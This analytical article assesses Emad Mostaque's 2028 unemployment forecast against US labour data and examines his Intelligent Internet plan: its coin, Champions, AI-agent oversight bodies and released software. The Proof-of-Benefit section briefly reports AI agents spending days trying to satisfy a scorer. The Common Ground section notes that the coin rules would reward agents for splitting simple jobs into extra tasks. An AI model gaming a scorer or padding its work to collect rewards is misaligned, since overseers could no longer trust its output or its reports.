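Mostaque made one forecast in the interview that anyone can check, although his host, Shapira, supplied the number. In 2023, after trying GPT-4, Shapira had bet that unemployment would rise by at least two percentage points within a year or two. It didn't, and he lost $200. In April 2026 he repeated the prediction. He looked up the current rate, which was 4.4% for February, and asked whether they would both go on record that it would be at least 6.4% by April 2028. Mostaque agreed, and said it would be "an additional five percent higher for young grads, at least".

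The government should publish the April 2028 rate in early May, about two weeks before the thousand days in Mostaque's book run out.

His forecast for graduates is ambiguous. If he meant five percentage points above the rate for everyone, he was forecasting at least 11.4%. If he meant five points above the graduates' own rate, which *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) gives as 5.6% for March 2026, he was forecasting at least 10.6%. He can't have meant literally five percent more than 6.4%, which is only 6.7%, because the graduates' rate was already further above the average than that. He also didn't say who counts as a young graduate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which publishes the best-known figures, counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree.

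Shapira guessed that the general US unemployment rate would be 13%, close to the peak of 14.8% in April 2020, when the pandemic had shut much of the economy. Mostaque wouldn't give a best guess, but said the US government would "roll out everything" to prevent that. He was replying to the 13%, so he didn't take back the 6.4%, but he did give himself an excuse if the rate stays low.

Unemployment would have to rise sharply to reach 6.4%. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists 6.9 million Americans as unemployed in November 2026. At 6.4% there would be about 11 million, so the number would have to grow by roughly 240,000 a month until April 2028. Some recessions haven't raised unemployment that much. Between November 2000 and April 2002, the same number of months, the rate rose from 3.9% to 5.9% as the dot-com boom ended. An equal rise now would leave the rate slightly below Mostaque's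 forecast.

### Copy the worker, then wait for a shock

Mostaque told Shapira that a company will be able to "push a button" and create the ten-dollar-a-month digital double described earlier from an employee's chat logs, drafts and other output, and even their face. He thinks the pandemic showed which jobs are at risk, because a job that people could do from home consists of messages, calls and files, which an AI can learn from.

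Mostaque doesn't expect companies to replace everyone as soon as they can, because "people don't like to fire people". He thinks they will stop hiring in calm times, starting with graduates, and dismiss staff when the next shock gives them a reason. He expected ordinary companies to start adopting AI agents in 2026 and to adopt them faster in 2027, and he expected the effect to appear in the jobs figures after that.

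There is good historical evidence for the part about shocks. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, studied decades of data on how technology has replaced workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). He found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed about level while the economy was growing, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

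Briggs thinks AI could displace up to 9% of American workers. In June he put this at about 15 million people over a decade, or 125,000 a month. That is about half the monthly increase Mostaque's forecast needs, even if none of the 15 million found other work.

A recession raises unemployment with or without AI, so a rate of 6.4% in April 2028 wouldn't by itself show that Mostaque was right about the cause. We would also have to know whether office workers lost their jobs faster than in earlier recessions, and whether those jobs came back.

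### Few layoffs and few openings

Economists disagree about whether the American job market is healthy. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the figures "awesomely strong" because few people are out of work, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak" because few are being hired.

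Layoffs are rare. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a four-week average of 195,000 new claims for unemployment benefit in early November, the lowest on record. In September, employers laid off 1% of their workers and hired the equivalent of 3.4%. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. Mostaque said this would happen without a shock, but it also happens when employers are uncertain about the economy for any other reason.

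Unemployment among recent graduates has fallen, contrary to Mostaque's forecast, from about 5.7% at the end of 2025 to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed. Their rate is about one point higher than everyone else's, compared with the five-point gap he predicted. Another 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning that they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree, and that share had barely changed since late 2025.

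*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of his claim about graduates. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly two points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because new graduates are starting to look for work. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. From these comparisons, they found no spike or significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates.

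Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates whom the official unemployment rate leaves out because they wanted a job but hadn't looked for one in the previous four weeks. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. Fairlie and Wu might have missed a small effect, though probably not one close to five points.

Mostaque told Shapira that AI became competent enough to replace workers only in December 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, uses the same date to argue the opposite case, saying that companies that blamed AI for earlier job cuts were using it as a scapegoat because it wasn't yet good enough to do the work. If both men are right about the date, the graduates of 2026 were the first to compete with capable AI, and problems in the job market before December 2025 need another explanation.

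### The layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, out of about 1.6 million monthly layoffs for all reasons.

The count could be wrong in either direction. It includes only cuts that a company announced and explicitly blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts made for other reasons, because it relies on companies' explanations, and adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Some companies may be cutting jobs to pay for AI, not because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said that whether or not individual jobs are being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is".

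If Mostaque's wave had begun, these announcements should be increasing. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, the most ever, but only 1,265 in October, the fewest of the year. Models improved over those months, so the number of announcements doesn't depend only on what AI can do.

Goldman Sachs has also estimated that AI's overall effect over a year was about 16,000 fewer new jobs a month, which raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. In June 2026 the bank's estimate was 11,000 a month in the industries that AI affects. For Mostaque's forecast to come true, unemployment would now have to rise by about 1.7 points a year, 17 times the increase Goldman attributed to AI.

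### The missing office workers

The evidence that companies have stopped hiring is much stronger. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The researchers estimate that if white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend, there would now be 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs.

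Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main white-collar sectors kept increasing their output while they lost workers. Mostaque would expect this if software were doing more of the work.

The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend you choose. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, earlier counted three million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using broad industries such as finance and business services. His institute's newer figure is half that. Neither figure measures how many people are out of work, because someone who would have become an insurance clerk may be a nurse instead.

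Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI seem to have been hurt the most. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study from August which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while across the wider economy it had hardly changed. This doesn't contradict Fairlie and Wu, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed either.

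### Did AI cause it?

AI can't have started the decline. White-collar employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no company had reorganised itself around a chatbot by then. Interest rates were rising quickly at the time, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The Burning Glass researchers say both may have contributed.

Levanon doesn't think over-hiring can explain much. Information companies, the group closest to the technology firms that hired so heavily, account for less than a tenth of the missing jobs he counts. Most of the rest are in banking, insurance, consulting, law and administrative support, which he says "didn't overhire. They simply stopped hiring." That weakens over-hiring as a rival explanation but doesn't rule out interest rates, which affect banks and consultants too.

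Graduates' job troubles began even earlier. For decades they had lower unemployment than the average worker, but Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, finds that they lost this advantage in early 2019, before either ChatGPT or the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes their troubles to low hiring across all industries, including ones that employ few graduates. It notes that the information sector, which is thought to be more exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of graduates.

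According to The Daily Upside, average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and researchers at the New York Fed attribute 64% of the rise to remote work. CBS News explains that managers find it harder to train beginners they never meet, so they prefer experienced people. This explanation is difficult to separate from Mostaque's. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. That would fit either explanation, because these may be both the jobs AI can do and the jobs in which managers are reluctant to train beginners.

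Goldman's figures suggest that AI played a minor part.

If AI had reduced employment by 11,000 jobs every month since April 2023, the total would be about 470,000, less than a third of the 1.5 million. Even that is generous to Mostaque, since AI was much weaker in 2023. AI has probably reduced hiring in some occupations, but it looks like one cause among several.

### Programmers and customer service

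If AI is replacing office workers anywhere, programmers and customer service staff should be among the first. Shapira told Mostaque that AI lets him do seven days of programming in one day, and that he no longer saw why he should hire an employee when he could run fifty agents.

The national figures show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Goldman's December note, according to Lichtenberg, finds that AI is holding back employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some tech jobs. Unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for all tech workers. Industries that use more AI also tend to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. The link is statistically significant, but it doesn't show which came first, since an already struggling company has a good reason to try AI.

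None of this comes close to what Shapira expected in 2023, when he thought one customer service worker could already do the work of ten. If employers had cut staff to match, and customers had asked for no more help than before, nine in ten of those jobs would have gone. A programmer who works seven times as fast can build more software, so six colleagues needn't lose their jobs.

### Could unemployment stay low even if he is right?

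The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so AI could do a lot of damage without raising it. People who give up looking aren't counted, and the American labour force shrank by a million in the year to November 2026. Building data centres also creates work, and Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with them are 319,000 above the normal trend.

The table shows what the November rate would have been if each of these groups had been out of work and looking for a job. These assumptions are deliberately extreme. Many people left the labour force to retire, for example, and most of the missing office workers are probably working elsewhere.

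| Who counts as unemployed | Rate |
|---|---|
| Official count | 4.0% |
| Plus everyone laid off because of AI since May 2023 | 4.1% |
| Plus the extra data-centre construction workers | 4.2% |
| Plus the million by which the labour force shrank | 4.6% |
| Plus the 1.5 million missing office workers | 4.9% |
| Plus all four groups | 5.7% |
| Mostaque's forecast for April 2028 | 6.4% |

Each row adds one group to the official count, except the row that adds all four. Even with all four, the rate is below 6.4%, so counting hidden unemployment doesn't make the forecast correct yet. Unemployment could rise later, when the data centres are finished and the construction work ends. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that the data-centre boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent ones.

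Slow adoption could also delay the effect. Goldman reports that 25% of American workplaces use AI and that 28.2% expect to use it in six months. At that pace, about a third would use it by April 2028. The share of workers affected is probably higher, because adoption has slightly exceeded companies' expectations and large employers use AI more. But a workplace can count as using AI without coming close to running a copy of every employee.

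Managers may not want to replace people even when they can. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, lists reasons for keeping employees whose work AI could do, including having people to boss around and to share the blame. Mostaque says something similar about firing. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a less cynical explanation. He compares a job to a sandwich in which the meat is shrinking but the bun is growing, because people spend less time on the task itself and more on checking and supervising.

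Pay may be a better test of Mostaque's theory than unemployment, since he says human thinking will lose its value. American hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by 3.7%. Real wages therefore fell, which fits his view, but the wage figure covers cooks and drivers as well as lawyers. A fall in the pay of office workers exposed to AI, relative to everyone else's, would be stronger evidence.

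If unemployment is below 6.4% in April 2028, the forecast will have failed, but Mostaque's account of what AI does to jobs could still be right. That account would look wrong if companies rehired their office workers after a recession, or if lower interest rates brought back entry-level jobs while AI kept spreading. Goldman expects another year of low hiring and few layoffs, with no recession in 2027 and a larger effect from AI in later years. If Goldman is right, Mostaque will have described the process fairly well but got the date wrong.

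### His earlier predictions

Mostaque has been making dated predictions about AI since at least 2023, and a few of those dates have passed. According to Analytics Drift, he told Peter Diamandis in an interview that year that ChatGPT would work on phones without an internet connection by the end of 2024. He was wrong about ChatGPT itself, which never did, but right about the technology. In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a small model that could run offline on an iPhone and roughly matched the model behind the original ChatGPT on Microsoft's tests.

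He did worse on jobs. In July 2023 he told analysts at the bank UBS that most of India's outsourced coders would lose their jobs within two years, according to CNBC. India's technology industry was still adding workers in the year to March 2025, its trade body Nasscom reported. Two predictions are too few for a track record, but they suggest that he is better at judging what models will be able to do than how soon employers will act on it, and the 6.4% forecast depends on what employers do.

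His best-known prediction isn't due yet. "There's no programmers in five years," he told an audience at Goldman Sachs, and he said the same to Diamandis. Hot Air's *Learn to code?* (2023) reported the claim in early July, which puts the deadline in mid-2028. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reports that he supported the prediction by saying AI had already generated 41% of the code on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share their work. That can't have been true of all the code there, because people had written most of it before such tools existed.

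Whether the prediction comes true depends partly on how "programmer" is defined. Mostaque may turn out to be nearly right if it means someone who types code by hand. He told Shapira that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had gone from writing 80% of his own code to asking who needs to look at code any more. But the prediction looks very unlikely to come true in the remaining 19 months if a programmer is anyone whose job is to make software. Mostaque still employed engineers in April 2026, though they had told him they would never need more people.

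## What is Intelligent Internet, and how much of it exists?

Intelligent Internet is a small company that gives away AI software, and also the name of a far larger plan for a worldwide network of public AI with its own currency. Mostaque presents the plan as his response to the two dangers he talks about, extinction and the end of paid office work. Anyone can download the software, but in the spring of 2026 the network still existed only as a document.

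According to IQ.wiki's *Milestones*, Mostaque founded the company on 1 April 2024, nine days after he left Stability AI. IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet* dates his master plan to 24 July 2025, about a month before his book on the thousand days.

### The plan in four lines

Mostaque, in *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper*, reduces the plan to four lines, which in plainer words are:

1. Create a currency, the Foundation Coin, and issue new coins only when somebody has done useful computing for the public.
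2. Give every person an AI agent of their own, with a digital wallet that only they can unlock.
3. Let these agents work together through a shared set of rules called Common Ground, without asking anyone's permission.
4. Build everything on open datasets, with a public record of where each one came from.

He sees the four as a loop. The coins pay for computing, the computing produces free AI and open data, and that work creates more coins.

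Mostaque was less committed to the coin when he went through the four lines with Shapira. Shapira asked whether babysitting for a neighbour would earn a coin, and Mostaque said "Eventually", but that only computation would count at the start. He thinks the public sector has less than 1% of the world's graphics chips, and he wants the coin to raise that share. But he said, "who knows if we'll get there with the time that we have", and he put free AI for everyone first. In the whitepaper, the coin pays for the free AI, so if the coin is delayed, the free AI will need other funding.

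### Agents, Champions and three layers

The personal agent is called II-Agent. In Mostaque's whitepaper, each person has one account, a cryptographic key that they create on their own phone or computer without showing identification. The agent keeps private information on the device. For each task, it chooses between a small model on the device, a larger public model, and a commercial model the user has an account with.

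The larger public models run on the computers of a Champion, an organisation that serves one country. Each Champion must give every citizen a published daily minimum of AI use. People can get more by proving they are a unique human, by lending the network their computer's spare time, or by connecting their own paid account with an AI company. The network would start with twelve Champions, with a goal of at least one in every country.

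Mostaque doesn't say how large the daily minimum would be. In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, he estimates that a person speaks about ten million tokens' worth a year, and that supplying that many tokens costs about $20. For Britain's 69 million people, that would be about $1.4 billion a year. He expects the price to fall a hundredfold within a year, which would cut Britain's bill to $14 million. A government could easily find $14 million a year, but $1.4 billion would need a serious source of income.

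The design has three layers:

- **The Foundation layer** is a single worldwide ledger, a shared record that nobody can quietly change. It keeps track of coins, datasets and accounts.
- **The Culture layer** consists of one further ledger for each Champion, with local rules on matters such as where data may be stored. Each has its own currency, called Culture Credits.
- **The Personal layer** is people's own devices, where their agents run.

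Each Champion would have to back its Culture Credits with a reserve of Foundation Coins. If the reserve fell too low, the Champion would have to raise fees, borrow or stop issuing credits. Governments that peg their currency to another one often face the same choice, and pegs tend to fail when many holders want to exchange their money at once. How well a Champion's peg would hold depends on the size of the reserve, which Mostaque hasn't set.

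### How the agents share work, and what they learn from

Under Common Ground, a person's main agent talks to them and drafts a plan. It then starts other agents to manage the project, and those managers start short-lived agents to do single tasks, such as searching the web or cleaning data. A manager accepts or discards each result, and the system logs every step. Mostaque argues that regulated industries need such a record before they can hand critical work to machines, which seems right. However, every project must begin with at least three tasks, and agents can earn coins for coordinating three or more in parallel, which gives them a reason to split a simple job into three.

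Before a dataset enters the record, software removes duplicates and any questions that also appear in popular AI tests, since a model that has seen the answers would score misleadingly high. Human reviewers then check samples and licences. Finally, the ledger stores a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Mostaque calls the result an Anchor-Set.

A hospital could use the hash to confirm that it has downloaded exactly the data the reviewers saw. The hash wouldn't show whether the data were accurate, or whether a model had learned from anything else. Mostaque told Shapira that he doesn't want any Reddit posts in his medical AI. To prove that none were used, someone would have to repeat the training from the listed data and get the same model.

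Private data, such as patient records, are harder to check for duplicates. The ledger would hold only a salted hash, a code computed after the owner mixes a secret random number, the salt, into the data. Mostaque writes that the network's inspectors would still check such data for duplicates without seeing them. But the salt is meant to stop anyone from telling from the codes whether two files are the same, so the inspectors would need some further cryptographic proof, which he doesn't describe.

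### Who would watch the network?

Two bodies made up mainly of AI agents would supervise everything. In the Guardian Lattice, Sentinels would check logs and receipts, Advisers would publish reports on risks, and Implementers would hold a key that can pause the network in an emergency. The Oracle Council would have fifteen seats, each held by an agent with a team of helpers. It would decide, among other things, how good a piece of work has to be to earn coins. A change would need ten votes and a human signature, and would take effect after thirty days.

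Mostaque wants new Guardians elected every six months, with votes that depend on stake. A stake is a deposit that a Champion locks up and loses if it cheats. Since only Champions have to put one up, they would apparently elect the agents that police them. A majority of Sentinels also has to approve any new Champion, and the founding Champions control the treasury until the Oracle Council takes over. Mostaque promises a network with "no hidden levers", and his plan does disclose these powers, but it would give most of them to the first twelve Champions.

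### From a question to a coin

Suppose a woman in Kenya asks her II-Agent what a letter from the tax office means.

1. Her agent decides that the question is too hard for her phone and sends it to Kenya's Champion.
2. The Champion runs an open model on its own computers and sends back an answer, which uses up part of her daily allowance.
3. The Champion issues a Proof-of-Benefit receipt. This contains a hash of the question, the answer and any files involved, along with the type of work, a quality score, the Champion's identity and the time.
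4. The Champions take turns to assemble blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger. The Champion whose turn it is puts the receipt into the next block.
5. The other Champions check that the score is high enough and that they can get hold of a random sample of the files. The block becomes final when Champions with at least two-thirds of the total stake have signed it.
6. The ledger creates fifty new coins, and the treasury takes a share that Mostaque hasn't fixed yet.

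A Champion that suspects a false receipt can dispute it. Kenya's Champion must then produce the files, and Sentinels repeat the check. If they find fraud, the network destroys the coins, and Kenya's Champion loses its licence and part of its stake.

If all twelve stakes are equal, eight Champions have to sign each block. The guarantee that they can't approve two conflicting versions of the ledger holds only while less than a third of the stake is dishonest or offline, so four colluding Champions would be enough to void it.

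The biggest weakness is that a receipt shows that a computer did some work and that the work scored well, but not that anybody needed it. Because a basic account requires no identification, a Champion could open thousands of accounts, ask itself questions and collect coins for the answers. The computing would be genuine, so Sentinels might find nothing wrong. Mostaque replies that accounts without proof of a real person stay at the basic allowance. That limits each fake account, but not the number of them. OpenAI's agents spent days in July 2026 trying to satisfy a scorer even though it paid them nothing, and this system would pay for good scores.

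The reward also doesn't depend on how much good the work does. Each block contains exactly one receipt and creates the same number of coins. A Champion could bundle a million answers under one hash, but it would get the same fifty coins as for a single answer, provided that both scored above the minimum.

Mostaque describes each Foundation Coin as "collateralized by a verifiable slice of cognition". Collateral is normally something a lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay, like a house. Nobody can seize the computing that went into explaining a tax letter, because it is already used up. Bitcoin miners can't recover the electricity they use either, but the computing behind a Foundation Coin may also have given somebody an answer.

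### Does the coin arithmetic work?

Mostaque caps the supply at 21 million coins. The first blocks create 50 coins each, and the reward halves after every two "epochs" of 105,000 blocks, so every 210,000 blocks. The total is

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21,000,000.

So the cap is right. But these numbers are the same as Bitcoin's, even though Mostaque says that his coin "halves twice as fast". He explains that the reward halves every two epochs "instead of four", which implies that Bitcoin's reward halves every 420,000 blocks. It actually halves every 210,000. If the Foundation Coin's reward did halve twice as often as Bitcoin's, the total would be 10.5 million.

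It can still halve in half as many years as Bitcoin if the network produces blocks about twice as often. Bitcoin averages one every ten minutes. Mostaque doesn't give a time between blocks, but he writes that slightly more than 99% of the coins will be circulating after about twelve years. The supply reaches 99% after roughly 6.7 halving periods, so the speed he has in mind can be calculated from these figures.

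| Time between blocks | Reward halves every | 99% of coins exist after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, as in Bitcoin | 4.0 years | 26.8 years |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 years | 13.4 years |
| 4.5 minutes | 1.8 years | 12.1 years |

His figures are consistent if a block appears every four and a half minutes. This is a strange mistake to leave in a currency's founding document, but he could easily fix it by stating the block time.

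At the same speed, the network would create about 5.8 million coins in its first year, or some 490,000 for each of twelve Champions if they shared them equally. To pay for $1.4 billion of AI, Britain's Champion would have to sell its coins for nearly $2,900 each. If AI became a hundred times cheaper, they would have to sell for about $29. People would need the coins to pay fees on the ledger, and Champions would need them for stakes and reserves, but that demand depends on the network already being popular.

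### Champions as companies

The "state champions" that Mostaque described to Shapira in April sound more like local utilities than companies that maintain a ledger. Each would run Intelligent Internet's free software for one country or state and supply AI to its schools, hospitals and government offices. Mostaque said "the equity is owned by every citizen in that state".

Three weeks later, in *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, he gave a different description. Each company starts with a capital of one dollar, sells shares to local people in a first round and to multinationals in a second, and then lists on a stock exchange. A citizen who can't afford or doesn't want shares would own nothing. He also called the companies "100% locally owned", which they couldn't remain after the second round. He may have a special class of shares in mind, but he didn't mention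 one.

He thinks the one-dollar start puts everyone who joins "in the money already". That is true only if later investors pay more than early ones did, and at that stage the company would have little besides a plan and software anyone can get for free.

The champions would earn money by reselling tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and by helping local businesses use AI. Mostaque told Shapira that he would like the champions to be among those two companies' biggest customers, because that might give them some influence over how the companies behave. The public alternative would therefore rely, at least at first, on firms whose incentives he distrusts.

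In his book, Mostaque wanted to start in a few small places and let others copy what worked. By May 2026 he said he had changed his mind "completely", because every country now wanted AI under its own control. He said governments were very happy with the idea, but he didn't name any, and he promised a series of announcements in the following months. At the end of April, a reviewer for a site that rates decentralised AI projects could not identify any Champions or any process for selecting them (Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*).

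### SAGE

SAGE, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine, is the part of the plan meant for governments. Mostaque told Shapira that it would track new technology and work out what each advance means for a particular country. Officials in Rwanda, for example, might use it to learn how a breakthrough in robotics would affect people there. It would work in many languages, and governments could run it on their own computers. He said "dozens of nations" had already lined up for it.

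SAGE was announced publicly at a conference in Riyadh in October 2025. FII Institute (2025), the Saudi foundation behind the conference, described it as a platform on which policymakers can test a policy in simulation before they adopt it. Local developers would be able to add their own tools through an app store. The institute wrote that it had developed SAGE with "global AI experts" but named neither Mostaque nor Intelligent Internet. Intelligent Internet's *The Blog* reports that Mostaque announced SAGE at the same event with Peter Diamandis, a member of the institute's board.

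These accounts can both be true, because sponsors often leave suppliers out of press releases. Mostaque told Shapira that his company was building the system, but someone who read only the institute's announcement would not know he was involved. Own Your Mind adds that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund runs the institute, which is awkward because the software is supposed to help other countries think for themselves.

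SAGE has had several launch dates. The institute planned to show an early version at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and to launch the full product at its 2026 conference. In April 2026 Mostaque said that the first proper version was nearly ready, that the first few dozen institutions would have it around June, and that everything would be open source in September. In May he promised "lots of announcements" from June.

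A search of the news and the web in December 2026 found no launch and no list of institutions. That is weak evidence that he missed the June date, since a government might not publicise a trial of an unfinished tool. It is unclear whether the September release happened, because the company could have put the code on GitHub without newspapers reporting it.

### What people can already use

The company has released a good deal of software for its size. II-Agent, which can build websites, do research and make presentations, first appeared in May 2025 and reached version 1 by the following spring. II-Commons is a searchable store of scientific papers. Own Your Mind counts nine AI models and twenty datasets that other developers can use to train their own models, including one with 2.2 million examples of medical reasoning. The reviewer ran the medical model on a home computer and reports that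 it and II-Agent both work.

| Part of the plan | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| II-Agent | released |
| II-Medical and other small models | released |
| Common Ground | software released, with no ledger to connect to |
| II-Commons and training datasets | released |
| SAGE | announced, not released |
| Champions | none named |
| Guardian Lattice and Oracle Council | described in the whitepaper |
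| Ledger and Foundation Coin | no working version, not even a test network |

The released software covers parts of the second, third and fourth lines of the plan, but none of the first. Any Foundation Coins offered for sale before the ledger exists are not genuine. Own Your Mind warns of an unofficial token that uses the company's initials.

II-Agent also depends heavily on other companies' AI. Intelligent Internet offers the online version with Google's Gemini 3, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Users can also run the agent with an open model on their own machine, but II-Agent itself is the surrounding software, which plans the work and operates the tools. The company reports that II-Agent scored 61.8% on Terminal Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Even if an outside tester got the same score, much of it would be due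 to the underlying model. The company's own published models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with extra training.

By May 2026 the newest posts on the company's blog were about video-making, long-running agents and physics. The company announced that a system called Logos had begun to produce results from first principles. Mostaque said on /brainpower that one of these results, that special relativity needs only one starting assumption instead of Einstein's two, had gone unnoticed for 121 years. But the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski published a derivation without the second assumption in 1910, five years after Einstein's paper, and others have improved on it since. The main idea was therefore already known, though the company may have added something in the details.

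### Did a small medical model beat GPT-5 and every doctor?

Mostaque told Shapira that a seven-billion-parameter medical model from the summer of 2025 was better than GPT-5 and all doctors. The closest published model is II-Medical-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Own Your Mind takes the model's scores from the company's own documents. II-Medical-8B averaged 70.49% on ten medical tests, and an updated version scored 46.8% on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI developed with doctors. The company considers the HealthBench score comparable to that of a Google medical model more than three times the size.

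That is a very good result for a model that runs on a home computer, but it isn't better than GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already scored 60% on HealthBench in May 2025, and GPT-5 scored higher than o3 when it came out that August. Mostaque may have mixed up two tests. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, which contains only the most difficult conversations, while the small model scored 46.8% on the regular HealthBench, which is easier.

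The claim about doctors has a little more support. OpenAI had some doctors write replies to HealthBench conversations without help from AI, and the models scored higher. But these were only a sample of doctors, and typing a reply to a stranger leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient. Own Your Mind says II-Medical isn't intended for clinical use.

### Who pays for it, and who runs it?

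Intelligent Internet trades under the name of a British company, L42 Ltd, and Mostaque is its only director. Own Your Mind reports about 18 staff, with six to eight engineers in Vietnam doing most of the work on the models. The company hasn't disclosed any investors, and its models and tools are free. The reviewer suggests that Mostaque may be paying for everything himself.

Eighteen people can write good software, particularly with AI agents to help them, and his engineers may be right that they need no more programmers. But creating a currency, a ledger and a supervised network of data centres in twelve countries also requires governments, banks and investors to sign contracts, and AI agents can't yet persuade a finance ministry to back a new kind of money.

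### His record at Stability AI

Mostaque had promised to give away powerful AI once before, and he did. Stable Diffusion worked and was free, and people have downloaded it more than 100 million times by Own Your Mind's count. His company, Stability AI, was much less successful as a business. It raised $174 million and reached a valuation of more than $1 billion, but Own Your Mind puts its projected 2023 loss at $153 million, against an income of $11 million. The $153 million is probably total spending, because press reports in 2024 put the company's computing bill at $99 million and its wages and other running costs at $54 million. The loss would then be about $142 million, still nearly thirteen times the income.

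In *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)*, Mostaque says that Stability had "like 6 million a month in revenue" when he decided to quit. An income of $11 million a year is less than $1 million a month, so sales would have had to grow very fast just before he left. The Information reported in May 2024 that Stability had taken in less than $5 million in the first quarter of that year, which ended eight days after his resignation. Unless he was counting contracts that hadn't been paid yet, his figure and that report can't both be right.

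Besides Mostaque's claims about his degree, Amazon and Stable Diffusion, the 2023 Forbes investigation looked at the partners he had named for his COVID-19 project. UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank all denied being partners, according to Own Your Mind. In July 2023, his co-founder, Cyrus Hodes, sued him for fraud, saying that Mostaque had bought Hodes's share of the company for $100 shortly before investors valued the company at $1 billion. That October, the investor Lightspeed complained to the board about Mostaque's mismanagement.

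Mostaque disputed the Forbes article, and Stability said that the lawsuit had no merit. The charge about his education was about whether he had a master's degree from Oxford or only a bachelor's, and Oxford gives its BA graduates a master's after a few years without further study. The denials from four international organisations are harder to explain away, and they matter more here because he is again describing partners he doesn't name. Own Your Mind treats all of these episodes as established fact, but the lawsuit establishes only that Hodes made the accusation.

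His history is a good reason to expect more free software from Intelligent Internet, but not to expect Champions. Stable Diffusion still works on the computers of people who downloaded it in 2022, regardless of what happened to Stability afterwards. But a daily allowance of AI for every citizen would end as soon as a Champion couldn't pay for its computers, which were Stability's largest expense.

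## Could Intelligent Internet lower the risk?

Mostaque thinks it could, but not by much. When Shapira asked him to imagine everybody backing the plan, he said his P(doom) would still hardly fall below 30 to 40%. A few minutes later he said he struggled to see it dropping below even 30%.

In both answers, Mostaque was saying how low his 50% could go, so a drop to only 45% under the plan would still be consistent with them. At best, the plan removes 10 to 20 percentage points, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the risk.

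That assumes everyone adopts the plan. If the chance of that is one in ten, and partial adoption does nothing, the overall risk falls only to 48 or 49%. A reduction of one percentage point would still save 80 million lives on average, so the plan would matter a great deal if his figures were right. But the same calculation would justify almost any scheme whose founder said it might save the world, so the size of the effect needs some support.

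Shapira's question also favors the plan a little, because it assumes that every government, company and citizen backs it. A world that cooperative would probably be safer with any sensible plan, so some of the 10 to 20 points may come from the cooperation rather than from Intelligent Internet.

Mostaque told Shapira the plan might help in five ways: advice for governments, an agent for each person, open data on morality and law, buying power over the big AI companies, and a network too large for an attacker to overcome.

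### Advice for governments

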